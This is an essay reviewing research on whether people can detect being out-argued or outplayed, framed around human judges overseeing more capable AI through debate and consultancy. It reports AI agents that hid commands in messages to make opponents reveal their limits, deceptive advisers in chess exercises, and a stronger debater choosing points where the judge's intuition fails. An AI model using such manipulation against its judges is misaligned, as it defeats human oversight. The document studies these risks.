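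Another possible explanation is that people in general are bad at guessing their rank and lean towards a flattering default. Suppose everyone in a class guesses that they are at the 65th percentile, whatever their ability. Students in the bottom quarter are at the 12.5th percentile on average, so they overestimate themselves by an average of 52.5 points. Students in the top quarter are at the 87.5th on average, so they underestimate themselves by an average of 22.5. In the grammar test, the bottom quarter overestimated themselves by 51 points and the top quarter underestimated themselves by 19. The pattern could therefore appear in a class where no student had any insight into their own rank, and the weak students were no worse than the strong ones at judging themselves.

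In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They gave 151 students and graduates pattern puzzles, each with two options for the missing piece. They used 48 puzzles to measure skill and another 90 to measure everything else, so that luck on the first set couldn't distort the results on the second. After each of the 90, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

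The Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared again, with a correlation of −0.57 between people's skill and how far they overestimated their rank. But the weaker participants were less confident in their answers than the stronger ones. Everyone was about equally unsure when they were wrong, but the stronger participants were much more confident when they were right, so their confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The weaker participants had less information, but McIntosh and colleagues found no sign that they used it less well. The low scores themselves accounted for the overestimation, and differences in self-monitoring slightly reduced it.

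McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect is a statistical artefact that reveals little about self-knowledge. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) also explain it statistically in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, and *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* reports little sign of it when people assess their own creativity. The idea that incompetent people are especially bad at recognising their own incompetence now looks doubtful.

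This doesn't undermine the marking experiment, because regression to the mean can't explain why weaker students marked other people's tests less accurately. That finding comes from only 36 people marking five tests each, but it would be surprising if people who knew less grammar marked it just as well. McIntosh and colleagues also report that resolution was smallest among the people who found the puzzles hardest, so a supervisor working near the limit of her ability should expect her confidence to be a poor guide to which of her verdicts are right.

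It also matters whether a question is hard or misleading. People who struggled with the pattern puzzles, which were hard, could tell that they were struggling. The card puzzles were misleading because their obvious answer is wrong, and students who solved almost none of them thought they had solved more than half. The canoe puzzle is misleading in the same way. If a stronger agent can choose which points to argue about, it will do better to choose ones where the judge's intuition is wrong than ones where she is merely confused.

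### Giving the better partner too little say

People don't always act on a difference in ability, even after someone has told them about it. *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015) studied 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China, who worked in pairs on a visual task. On each of 256 trials, a faint target appeared in the first or second of two short displays, and each man said which display it was in and how sure he was. When the two disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to decide for both (method as described by Medical Xpress in *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions*, 2015).

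When two partners disagreed, exactly one of them was right, and about 70% of the time it was the better partner. Yet when the better partner had the final say, he chose the weaker one's answer in more than 40% of cases. When the weaker partner had the final say, he chose the better one's answer only about half the time. Had he decided by coin toss, the pair would have been right 50% of the time, whereas always deferring would have made them right 70% of the time. The men could also see how confident their partners were, so they probably did somewhat better than a coin toss, but they clearly weighted the two opinions more equally than they should have.

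This equality bias persisted when the researchers showed the men how well each of them was doing, when the researchers paid for correct decisions, and when they secretly made one man's task harder to widen the gap between them. So the bias can't be just a failure to recognise who is better. Bahador Bahrami, the senior author, suggests that people may want to share responsibility for mistakes, that weaker partners may want to feel included, and that stronger ones may not want to shut anyone out. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that people in small groups tend to match each other's displays of confidence, which makes differences in ability harder to see.

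Confidence is an unreliable guide to who is right. Pairs often settle disagreements by adopting the more confident person's answer, which works well when more confident people are more accurate. But when most people are confidently wrong, pairs that do this perform worse than their members would alone, a result that *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes as "two heads are worse than one."

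The way partners exchange opinions can greatly affect how much weight each partner gets. Hertz, Romand-Monnier and colleagues (2016), in *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, had pairs look for an odd item in a display. Pairs who answered privately before discussing their disagreements gave the less reliable partner too much credit. In pairs who discussed the answer from the start without committing to one, the more reliable partner rightly dominated, even though the researchers had secretly added noise to one partner's display. People may find it easier to yield to a better partner if they haven't already committed to an answer.

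Minson and colleagues (2011) found that feedback about accuracy didn't make people give more weight to a partner's later estimates. People yielded more, and their accuracy improved more, when they asked about the reasons for their partner's estimates than when they explained their own. This is a point in favour of letting judges question debaters, at least when the debaters are honest.

### Judging advisers without an answer key

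Much of the other evidence comes from experiments in which a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure how far the participant moves towards the adviser's estimate, as a share of the distance between the two initial estimates. Ignoring the adviser scores 0%, averaging the two estimates scores 50%, and adopting the adviser's estimate scores 100%.

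Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. So people gave more weight to advisers who seemed better, but they gave even those described as high quality slightly less weight than their own judgement.

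People can also learn which advisers are good without being given a description of them. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found in 2000 that people quickly form opinions of advisers from the quality of their advice. To some extent, people can do this even if they never find out the right answers. Jaquiery and Yeung's *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (2024) reports nine experiments with 360 participants and computer-generated advisers. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots in some experiments and answered questions about the dates of historical events in others. Each participant spent time with two advisers and then chose which one to consult on later questions.

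Participants could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones without being shown the right answers. They also tended to choose advisers who agreed with them. When one adviser was more accurate and the other agreed with them more often, participants who had been shown the right answers overwhelmingly chose the more accurate one. Among those who hadn't, some preferred accuracy and some preferred agreement.

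Preferring advisers who agree with you isn't as foolish as it looks. Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose you are right with probability p and your adviser with probability a. If your mistakes are unrelated, the chance that you agree is

pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

The first term covers the cases where you are both right and the second those where you are both wrong. On the dot task, Jaquiery and Yeung adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time. Here is how often a person would agree with a good adviser and a mediocre one at three levels of ability:

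| Your own accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is right 80% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 62.6% | 54.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 46% |

Someone who is right 71% of the time will agree more often with the better of two advisers, and can use that to tell them apart. Someone who is only guessing will agree equally often with both, so can't tell which is better. On misleading questions, where people are usually wrong, they agree more often with the worse adviser, who therefore looks like the better one. People therefore need some ability of their own before they can use agreement to judge advisers, much as Levy suspected.

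The calculation also assumes that the adviser isn't trying to please. Jaquiery and Yeung point out that people will trust an adviser too much if it shares their biases or tailors its advice to what they already believe. In earlier experiments from their laboratory, participants came to trust advisers who agreed with them more often. This effect was stronger without feedback, but feedback didn't remove it entirely. Participants could also pick up how well an adviser's confidence matched its accuracy.

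People can know that an adviser is good and still not use its advice well. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 participants judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisers. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, another was 20 points less accurate, and others differed in how confident they were or how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. In the first experiment, participants saw the right answer after every trial. In the second, the researchers also told them how accurate and confident both they and the adviser were.

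Participants adjusted to the different advisers, and their answers usually improved. But they were substantially less accurate than they would have been if they had made the best possible use of the same information, as calculated trial by trial with Bayes' rule. They gave too much weight to their own judgements and didn't consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to each question. They did this even when they had been given their own and the adviser's records, and especially with the better advisers. Because the advisers were computer programs, politeness and shared responsibility can't be the only reasons people give a better partner too little weight.

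### When the better reasoner gives reasons

The advisers in these experiments gave only an answer, sometimes with a level of confidence. A person who can explain an answer has a considerable advantage if the listener can check the explanation. Suppose Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Many people say there's no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But if she is, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. The answer is yes either way, and a listener can see that the argument works without knowing anything about the person making it.

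In 2014, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier used reasoning puzzles of this kind and found that many people switched to the right answer after reading a good argument for it, even when nothing in the argument showed how confident its author was. Very few switched to a wrong answer. Groups solve such puzzles better than individuals, and good arguments explained this better than confidence did. This is the most hopeful result for anyone who wants people to judge debates, but the puzzles had short, complete solutions. Unlike the students who discussed the canoe puzzle with GPT-4.5, the participants also weren't facing a much better reasoner who had set out to defend a wrong answer.

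Jurors often hear arguments that they can't check. In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested that testimony from an opposing expert would protect jurors from junk science. Researchers tested this by giving mock jurors a trial transcript in which a defence expert presented either sound or flawed research. When the prosecution called its own expert, the jurors were more sceptical of all the expert testimony and returned more guilty verdicts. This happened whether or not the defence expert's research was sound, and whether or not the opposing expert discussed the methods behind that research.

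In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett (2005) looked for the reason in three further studies. She examined jurors' attitudes in a sexual harassment trial, the effect of experts' credentials on how people judged research about children's suggestibility, and possible improvements to the safeguard in a murder trial. A traditional opposing expert again made jurors doubt everyone instead of helping them see which research was sound. The improvements showed some promise, but Levett thought they needed more testing.

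Being more sceptical of everything doesn't help a judge find the truth. Suppose a juror accepts 70% of sound testimony and 60% of flawed testimony. If an opposing expert lowers both figures by 20 percentage points, she will make fewer mistakes about flawed testimony but more about sound testimony, and the gap between the two figures will still be 10 points. If she hears equal amounts of each, she'll be right as often as before. For debate to work, the opponent's objections have to reduce her acceptance of false claims more than her acceptance of true ones.

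Opposing experts had more success in a mock sexual assault trial with 155 participants. More jurors voted not guilty when a defence expert explained the limits of an invalid comparison of hair samples. Instructions from the court made no difference. But all the jurors were given invalid hair evidence, so we can't tell whether they understood the flaw or would have been just as sceptical of sound evidence after hearing a confident critic.

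### Comparing two others and comparing someone with yourself

The weak students in the grammar experiment had almost none of the help that people had in the more encouraging studies. Nobody told them which answers were right or gave them reasons, and they had got more than half of the questions wrong. In the more encouraging studies, participants who chose accurate advisers had either seen the right answers or done well enough alone for an adviser's agreement with them to suggest that the adviser was accurate. People who solved reasoning puzzles after reading an argument could check the argument themselves.

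Feedback didn't remove the equality bias, however, and it didn't get Zonca and colleagues' participants to make full use of good advice. The difference may be that Jaquiery and Yeung's participants chose between two advisers, while the men in the equality-bias experiment had to weigh a partner's judgement against their own, which people seem to find much harder to do fairly. If so, a judge might do better in a debate, where she compares two arguers, than in a consultancy, where she can compare the consultant's view only with her own. None of these experiments tested that, and debaters that are copies of one AI system don't differ in ability anyway.

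Developers of very capable AI can give judges feedback on practice questions, but not on questions that nobody can answer yet. Track records have the same limit. Judges will also do worse than chance on some of these unanswered questions, and they won't know which ones.

### How much of a change people remember

A judge who can't assess the other party's ability might still notice that her own mind has changed. Wolfe and Williams's experiments on beliefs about spanking are the most direct test of whether people remember such a change. The researchers invited only students who had started on one side or the other, answering 1 to 3 or 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale where 9 meant completely believing that spanking is effective.

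In the first experiment, 128 students came to the laboratory seven to eleven weeks later. Each read about 1,900 words on the scientific evidence about spanking, knowing that the text would present only one side. One text argued that studies showing harm had serious flaws, and the other discussed spanking's long-term harms. About half of the students read the side they already believed. After a short break and some memory and comprehension tests, the students rated their current belief and handed in the sheet. They then got another sheet on which to recall their original answer.

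The second experiment, with 117 students, was closer to ordinary studying. Students in the first experiment had read the text on a screen that revealed one sentence at a time, but these students had it on paper and could underline it and take notes. Afterwards, they listed as much evidence as they could remember for and against spanking.

To combine the two sides, Wolfe and Williams reversed the scale for students who had started out believing in spanking. A score of 1 therefore stands for the most extreme version of a student's original view, 5 for being unsure, and anything higher for having crossed to the other side. The averages were:

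| Text the student read | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read the opposing text changed their belief by 1.79 points on average, but they remembered a change of only 0.44 points, about a quarter of the real one. The second experiment had almost the same result, with a real change of 1.74 points and a remembered change of 0.44.

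Some of this recall error has nothing to do with persuasion. Students who read a text that agreed with them also recalled a more moderate belief than they had reported, by 0.42 points in both experiments. We'd expect this if people forget, particularly since Wolfe and Williams had selected students with answers near the ends of the scale, where most errors will be towards the middle. Compared with the agreeing text, the opposing text increased the recall error by about 0.9 points and the change in belief by about 1.4 points. On this more cautious comparison, students failed to remember roughly two-thirds of the change that the argument caused.

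These averages could hide large differences between people. Some students may have remembered their original answer perfectly while others thought they had never changed their minds. Wolfe and Williams found that students whose beliefs changed more remembered their original beliefs less accurately. They found no sign that understanding the text helped. Students who were better at recognising its sentences, answering questions about it or listing its evidence were no better at remembering what they used to think.

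Rating their current belief first might have influenced the students' memories, but reversing the order in a later study by Wolfe and Williams made no difference. In *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change* (2017), Jarrett cautions that the results might be different for extreme or deeply held beliefs. The students' answers were near the ends of the scale, but few of them had children, and Wolfe and Williams chose the topic partly because they expected students not to be very committed to their views. People are probably also not very committed to their views on many questions they put to an AI system, or on most technical questions they might have to judge as supervisors.

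### Why people misremember their old views

The psychologist Michael Ross suggested in 1989 that people work out their old attitudes from what they think now and whether they are likely to have changed, rather than recalling them directly. Most people assume that their views are fairly stable, so they conclude that they have always thought more or less what they think today. Wolfe and Williams add that the text may be what comes to mind most easily, having replaced any vague impressions the students had at the beginning of the semester. Some students may not have had an opinion until they filled in the first questionnaire, in which case they had little to remember.

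The same bias appears when people change their minds in other ways. In 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own position. The students' attitudes shifted, and they remembered their earlier attitudes as similar to their new ones. George Goethals and Richard Reckman's 1973 experiment on school bussing is closer to being out-argued in conversation. High-school students discussed bussing in small groups with others who shared their view and one person, working for the researchers, who argued strongly for the other side. The students moved towards that person's position and remembered their original views as closer to it than they had been.

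People can also report changes in their views that didn't happen. After reading arguments on both sides of a controversial issue, people often say their views have become more extreme. Wolfe and Williams note that ratings taken before and after reading usually don't show this. A judge who says an argument has made her more certain may be wrong about that too.

Experiments on choice blindness are more striking because they involve no long delay. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked them to pick the more attractive face. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and readily gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. In later experiments, researchers secretly reversed some of people's answers to moral and political questions,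 and many people defended the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. These experiments show that a fluent explanation of why you hold a view is weak evidence that you held it before someone asked. They don't show that people fail to notice being persuaded, because no one had argued with the participants.

Hynie, O'Hagan and colleagues (2026), in *"I must have been confused." Thinking about thinking in refugee status decision-making*, reviewed recent research on how well people understand their own thinking. They did this because officials who decide refugee claims often conclude that a person who can't explain a gap in their memory or a past decision is lying. From 7,885 articles, they selected 62 papers containing 108 studies, all published since 2016 and all on adults without conditions that might affect their thinking.

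Researchers who conducted a scoping review concluded that people are rarely completely unaware of how they reach their judgements, but that their understanding can be incomplete, mistaken or outside conscious awareness. This conclusion is milder than the spanking experiments alone might suggest. A scoping review maps the research on a subject without grading its quality, so it can't establish how often people get their own reasons wrong. Still, it gives reason for caution about treating a judge's explanation of why she changed her mind as a record of what happened.

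### Noticing during the argument

None of the recall experiments measured what people noticed while they were reading or listening. A student who circled the wrong number when recalling her answer from two months earlier might still have known, as she read, that the text was influencing her. A student who correctly remembered answering 2 and now answered 5 might have realised that she had moved only when she saw the two numbers side by side. Errors of recall therefore show that people can't reliably reconstruct a change afterwards, but leave open whether they noticed it at the time.

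Asking people during the argument would be more direct, but the question might give them the idea. People judging a debate or talking to a chatbot should find it easier to remember their earlier view, because they held it minutes ago rather than weeks ago, but choice blindness suggests they could still get it wrong.

A simple remedy for the memory problem is for the judge to write down her answer and her confidence before the argument starts and again after each step. She can then see where she began and which step changed her view, though not whether she was right to change it. Committing to an answer at the outset may also make her less willing to change it when the other side is right, since the pairs that Hertz and colleagues studied gave the weaker partner too much say when they had answered privately first.

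## Negotiations and games in which the score shows who was outplayed

In a negotiation over money, unlike in most arguments, a researcher can often tell how well each person did. The researcher first gives each side a private limit, such as the lowest price a seller may accept. Afterwards, the researcher scores each side by its share of the money between the two limits and asks both sides how they think it went. The negotiators may never see their scores.

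### Why poor bargains feel like good ones

In *Did You Really Get a Great Deal?*, Harvard's Program on Negotiation tells the story of Jill, who advertises her car for $2,800 but would accept $2,300. A buyer haggles her down to $2,450. From the fuss he made, Jill guesses that he wouldn't have gone above $2,500. She can then work out how much of the bargaining range she took:

share = (price − her minimum) / (his limit − her minimum) = 150 / 200 = 75%

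Jill knows the price and her own minimum, but she has only guessed the buyer's limit. If he would have paid $2,800, the range was $500 and she took only 30% of it. She'd feel equally pleased whether her guess was right or wrong. Her guess also depends on how much fuss the buyer made, and a good haggler makes a fuss whatever his limit is.

In *Claiming a large slice of a small pie*, Richard Larrick and George Wu tested whether people generally make this mistake. In three experiments, each with 156 to 266 participants, business students bargained for 45 minutes over the price of motorcycle parts. On average, the students thought they had taken between 56% and 72% of the bargaining range, according to Medical Xpress' *Most People Don't Bargain as Well as They Think They Do* (2007). The buyer's and seller's shares must add up to 100%, so the true average was 50%. The bias remained in the third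 experiment, even though Larrick and Wu paid students for accurate guesses about the other side's limit.

Larrick and Wu think this happens mainly because bargaining corrects only one kind of mistake, though vanity could also explain it. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $2,600. Half of the sellers he might meet think his limit is $2,800 and half think it's $2,400, so their guesses are right on average. The sellers who guessed $2,800 hold out for too much, and he refuses until they lower their estimate to about $2,600. The sellers who guessed $2,400 ask for a little less than that, and he agrees after some haggling. These sellers got the worst deals but still think his limit is $2,400, so the average guess has fallen to $2,500.

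Larrick and Wu call this asymmetric disconfirmation. It suggests that experience alone may not make people better at noticing a poor deal. Larrick and Wu point out that if negotiators always believe they are taking 70% of the range, "they will rarely stop to scrutinize their skills." Something similar probably happens with arguments. Someone whose sound argument you wrongly reject will often try again, but someone whose bad argument you accept has no reason to say any more about it.

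People do suspect that they could have done better when the other side agrees too quickly. Adam Galinsky and colleagues found in 2002 that negotiators were less satisfied when their first offer was accepted immediately, even when they had earned more. But a skilled bargainer can easily avoid giving this clue by hesitating before accepting.

### Gains that neither side sees

Many negotiations cover more than one issue, and both sides can do badly without either outplaying the other. Suppose an employer and a new recruit both want her to start in June, but each assumes the other would prefer September. They compromise on July, and both feel they have won a concession. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators begin by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. They learn about shared interests mostly in the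 first few minutes. A substantial number never realise that both sides want the same thing on some issue, and settle for a worse deal.

A more perceptive negotiator can exploit this mistake. An employer who realises that the recruit also wants June can pretend to prefer September, then concede June in exchange for a lower salary. Kathleen O'Connor and Peter Carnevale called this kind of misrepresentation "nasty but effective" in 1997. The recruit would probably think the employer had been generous.

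People also miss trades between issues on which they disagree. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, had people negotiate a lease with an AI landlord. Each side had a private table of points for every issue. These are some of the points for the utilities included in the rent:

| Utilities included | Tenant's points | Landlord's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 95 | 100 |
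| All except electricity | 55 | 65 | 120 |
| All, plus cleaning | 100 | 35 | 135 |
| Everything | 110 | 20 | 130 |

A second issue has the same points with the roles reversed. If the two sides choose the middle option on both issues, each gets 55 + 65 = 120 points. If the tenant gets utilities and cleaning, and the landlord gets the equivalent on the second issue, each gets 100 + 35 = 135. Choosing the middle options therefore loses each side 15 points, but neither can see this from their own table.

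These missed gains can be large. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a paper about AI help in negotiations, uses a game in which people trade coloured chips that are worth different amounts to different players. The paper reports that groups of people achieved only 54% of the greatest possible joint gain, partly because they favoured one-for-one swaps that seemed fair. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), an AI system suggested improvements to deals that pairs of people had already reached. People who received suggestions rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who didn't.

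### What satisfaction measures

Outside an experiment, a negotiator rarely learns the best deal the other side would have accepted. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, note that her feelings about the negotiation are often her only feedback. They developed a questionnaire to measure these feelings, which they call subjective value. It asks people how they feel about the deal, themselves, the process and their relationship with the other side. These feelings are worth measuring in their own right, since people may reasonably accept a little less money to stay on good terms with a colleague. But someone outplayed by a polite and attentive negotiator could give high ratings on all four.

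Negotiators' satisfaction depends heavily on whom they compare themselves with. In *What makes negotiators happy?* (Novemsky and Schweitzer, 2004), 354 students bargained in pairs over a used truck. The experimenter pretended to have started the debriefing too early, had one pair announce their price, and then asked the students how satisfied they were. Although the announcement didn't change their own deals, buyers were more satisfied if the announced price was $5,500 than if it was $4,500, and sellers were more satisfied if it was $4,500.

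In a second experiment, with 188 students, the agreed price only weakly predicted satisfaction, especially among buyers. Across their five studies, Novemsky and Schweitzer found that people became more satisfied when they learned that they had done better than others in the same role, but less satisfied when they learned that they had done better than the person they negotiated with. They suggest that the second comparison draws attention to the money the other side kept. A negotiator who believed she had taken nearly all the available money may be disappointed to learn that she took less, even if she still took most of it.

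*Win-Win in Distributive Negotiations* describes four experiments on asking the other side, "How does my offer compare to your minimum price?" The question can leave sellers with less money but happier with the deal, because sellers who are thinking about their minimum tend to make counteroffers closer to it, and any price above it then looks good to them. So people's satisfaction with a deal is a poor measure of whether they were outplayed.

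### Expert and novice negotiators

Experts seem to bargain better than novices. Margaret Neale and Gregory Northcraft compared professional negotiators with students in 1986 and found that the professionals were better at finding trades that benefited both sides. Describing the choices as gains or as losses still influenced both groups.

A novice who expects a skilled negotiator to produce many clever arguments could easily miss the skill. Neil Rackham and John Carlisle observed 48 successful negotiators in the 1970s and found that they gave 1.8 reasons per argument, compared with 3.0 for average negotiators. Each additional reason gives the other side another chance to find a weak one. The successful negotiators were also more likely to say that they always set aside time to review a negotiation afterwards. The research was not designed to test whether a novice facing an expert would notice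 the difference.

### Bargaining with AI

AI systems don't always bargain well. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that AI negotiators could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get better deals. Their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. In a trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o could match people's gains, but a statistical program designed for the game gained the most. The GPT-4o agents made generous proposals that others were likely to accept. Much stronger models have come out since, so these results may not be a good guide to current ones.

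*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest study of AI negotiation, a competition in which 253 entrants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times, over a chair, a lease and a job offer. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) reports a later version with more than 180,000 negotiations.

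The agent that took the most value for itself sent messages containing hidden commands that tricked its opponents into revealing their limits. Those opponents were among the least satisfied in the competition. The overall winner, which prepared carefully before each negotiation, took more for itself than 93% of agents, yet its opponents were more satisfied than those of 97% of agents. The winner was also one of the best at finding trades that helped both sides, so some of its opponents probably had good reason to be satisfied and were not necessarily fooled.

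The competition also included 259 people, who negotiated with the agents 1,550 times and filled in the subjective-value questionnaire after each negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues report that people's ratings of the agents correlated at 0.54 with those given by other AI agents. They don't compare people's ratings with how well those people did. That comparison could show whether people who had lost out to an agent knew it.

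Parmar and Silpasuwanchai came closer with their AI landlord, which ran on GPT-4. Their 32 participants played tenants and negotiated over one, three, five or seven issues. The tenants' payoffs, as a share of the highest possible, held up with three issues but fell sharply with five and seven. After each negotiation, participants rated how confident they were that they had got the best possible outcome, and this confidence also fell as the number of issues rose. So people can apparently tell when a negotiation has become too complicated for them. But Parmar and Silpasuwanchai didn't compare each person's confidence with that person's result, so we can't tell whether the people who did worst were also the least confident.

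When a display estimated which options the landlord would accept, people's payoffs held steady as the number of issues rose, and they felt more confident. But everyone had first negotiated without the display, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

People also bargain differently when they think the other side is an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play a game in which groups of three divided 12 points and any two players could make a deal. All the players were human, but the game labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. When people faced one opponent labelled as AI and one labelled as human, their first proposals gave the supposed AI about 2.5 points on average and the supposed human about 3.3. The experiment didn't test whether people would notice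 a real AI getting the better of them.

None of these studies tested whether individual participants knew that an AI had outplayed them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest, although AI agents did all the bargaining. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a marketplace for 69 of its employees to trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each person beforehand about what they wanted to buy and sell.

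Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, it randomly gave each person an agent based on either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, without telling them which. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12, so these differences were sizeable. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

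People rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and ranked the results side by side. Seventeen preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this more strongly than the rankings do. Twenty-eight people are too few to rule out a modest preference for Opus, and someone might sensibly rank a run first because it got her a snowboard she wanted, even if she overpaid by a few dollars. Also, nobody had told the participants to look for a difference between the agents. Still, the study shows that people can be at a real disadvantage without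 judging their deals less fair, even when the deals involve their own belongings.

### Chess players with lying advisers

A chess player always knows when she has lost, but if she was taking advice, she may not know whose advice made her lose. Volunteers played a game called Deception Chess as a rough model of people relying on AI systems that might be lying to them. A weak player faces a computer that would normally beat her. Three advisers who play better than she does discuss every move with her, but two of them secretly want her to lose.

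In the first game, the player had an estimated Elo rating of 800 to 900 and the best advisers about 1500 to 1600, a gap at which the weaker side's expected score is around 2%. The player won, but when asked who had been honest, he gave a 70% chance to one of the liars. The liars had given mostly good advice early on to gain his trust. Later, the honest adviser suggested a strong move that gave up a pawn, and the player rejected it because it looked suspicious.

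The second player was new to chess and had trouble with the notation. At a critical moment, a lying adviser told him to capture a rook, and the honest one insisted this would be a terrible blunder. Time was running short, so the player took the rook, lost his queen on the next move and eventually lost the game. Afterwards he said he was sure the adviser who had suggested the capture was a liar. He hadn't understood that there were two liars, but once he knew, he picked out the second with 90% confidence.

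The first player won while trusting a liar, and the second lost despite identifying both liars, so the result of a game does not reliably show whether the player spotted the liars. Someone who knows that an adviser is lying still has to find a good move, and may not have time to work one out. The organiser never got beyond these two games, so we can't use them to estimate how often liars succeed.

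*AI debate* describes a related exercise in which a stronger player wrote the parts of honest and deceptive "AIs" arguing about chess positions. In the first position, all three readers who posted an answer chose the move that the deceptive side recommended. The two moves were close in strength, so this wasn't a serious mistake. But one reader at first favoured the honest side, then turned against it because its analysis ran too many moves ahead to check. Another, an expert rated 2100, dismissed the honest side's main objection as "total nonsense", although the writer really believed it.

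In the second position, readers could question both sides, and the choice mattered much more. The honest side's move gave White an advantage worth about two pawns, while the deceptive side's move left White about two pawns behind. After questioning both, one reader thought there was a 75% chance that the deceptive side was trustworthy, and he played its move. He had tested several replies to the move but never asked the honest side about the reply that refuted it. The two sides could answer only his questions, not each other, so the honest side had no chance to point out that reply. When he learned the answer, he said he had been "way overconfident".

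### Lies in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy gives much more evidence about lying. Seven players compete to control a map of Europe. They make deals in private conversations, then write down their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. Players often promise to support each other and then attack, so a player may discover a lie within minutes.

In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues published a study of 17,289 messages from games of Diplomacy between experienced players. Senders marked whether each message was truthful, and recipients marked whether they believed it. Only about one message in 20 was a lie, and players missed most of the lies. A computer model that used the conversation and the balance of power on the board predicted lies nearly as well as the players did. Vlad Niculae and colleagues had found in 2015 that sudden changes in how positive or polite two allies were to each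 other could help predict a betrayal, so messages do contain faint clues.

Being more suspicious wouldn't necessarily help. About five in every 100 messages are lies. A player who doubts one in ten of the 95 true messages will wrongly doubt nine or ten, about twice the number of lies. These mistakes hurt a player in Diplomacy, because players need to trust others to form alliances.

In 2022, Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Cicero combined a language model with a program that planned its moves. It scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. During the games, no player wrote anything suggesting they thought they were talking to an AI, although one voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game.

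These people failed to notice what kind of opponent they had, but they could see from the map who was winning. In a 2024 study, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games between people and Cicero. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but was still limited at persuading and deceiving them. Its opponents seem to have lost mainly because it planned better moves, so its record is little evidence of whether they would have noticed a better arguer.

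## Experiments on persuasion by AI and whether people notice it

To find out whether people notice a better arguer, researchers need an AI system that argues better than people do, and until recently it wasn't clear that one existed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that had compared AI with human persuaders by May 2025, with 17,422 participants in total, and found practically no difference in persuasiveness. But seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than current models.

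### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against much better human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

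The human persuaders included 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Another 56 were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight hours researching them and could win up to £1,000.

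The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings, compared with the non-political chats, and how much further the AI moved them.

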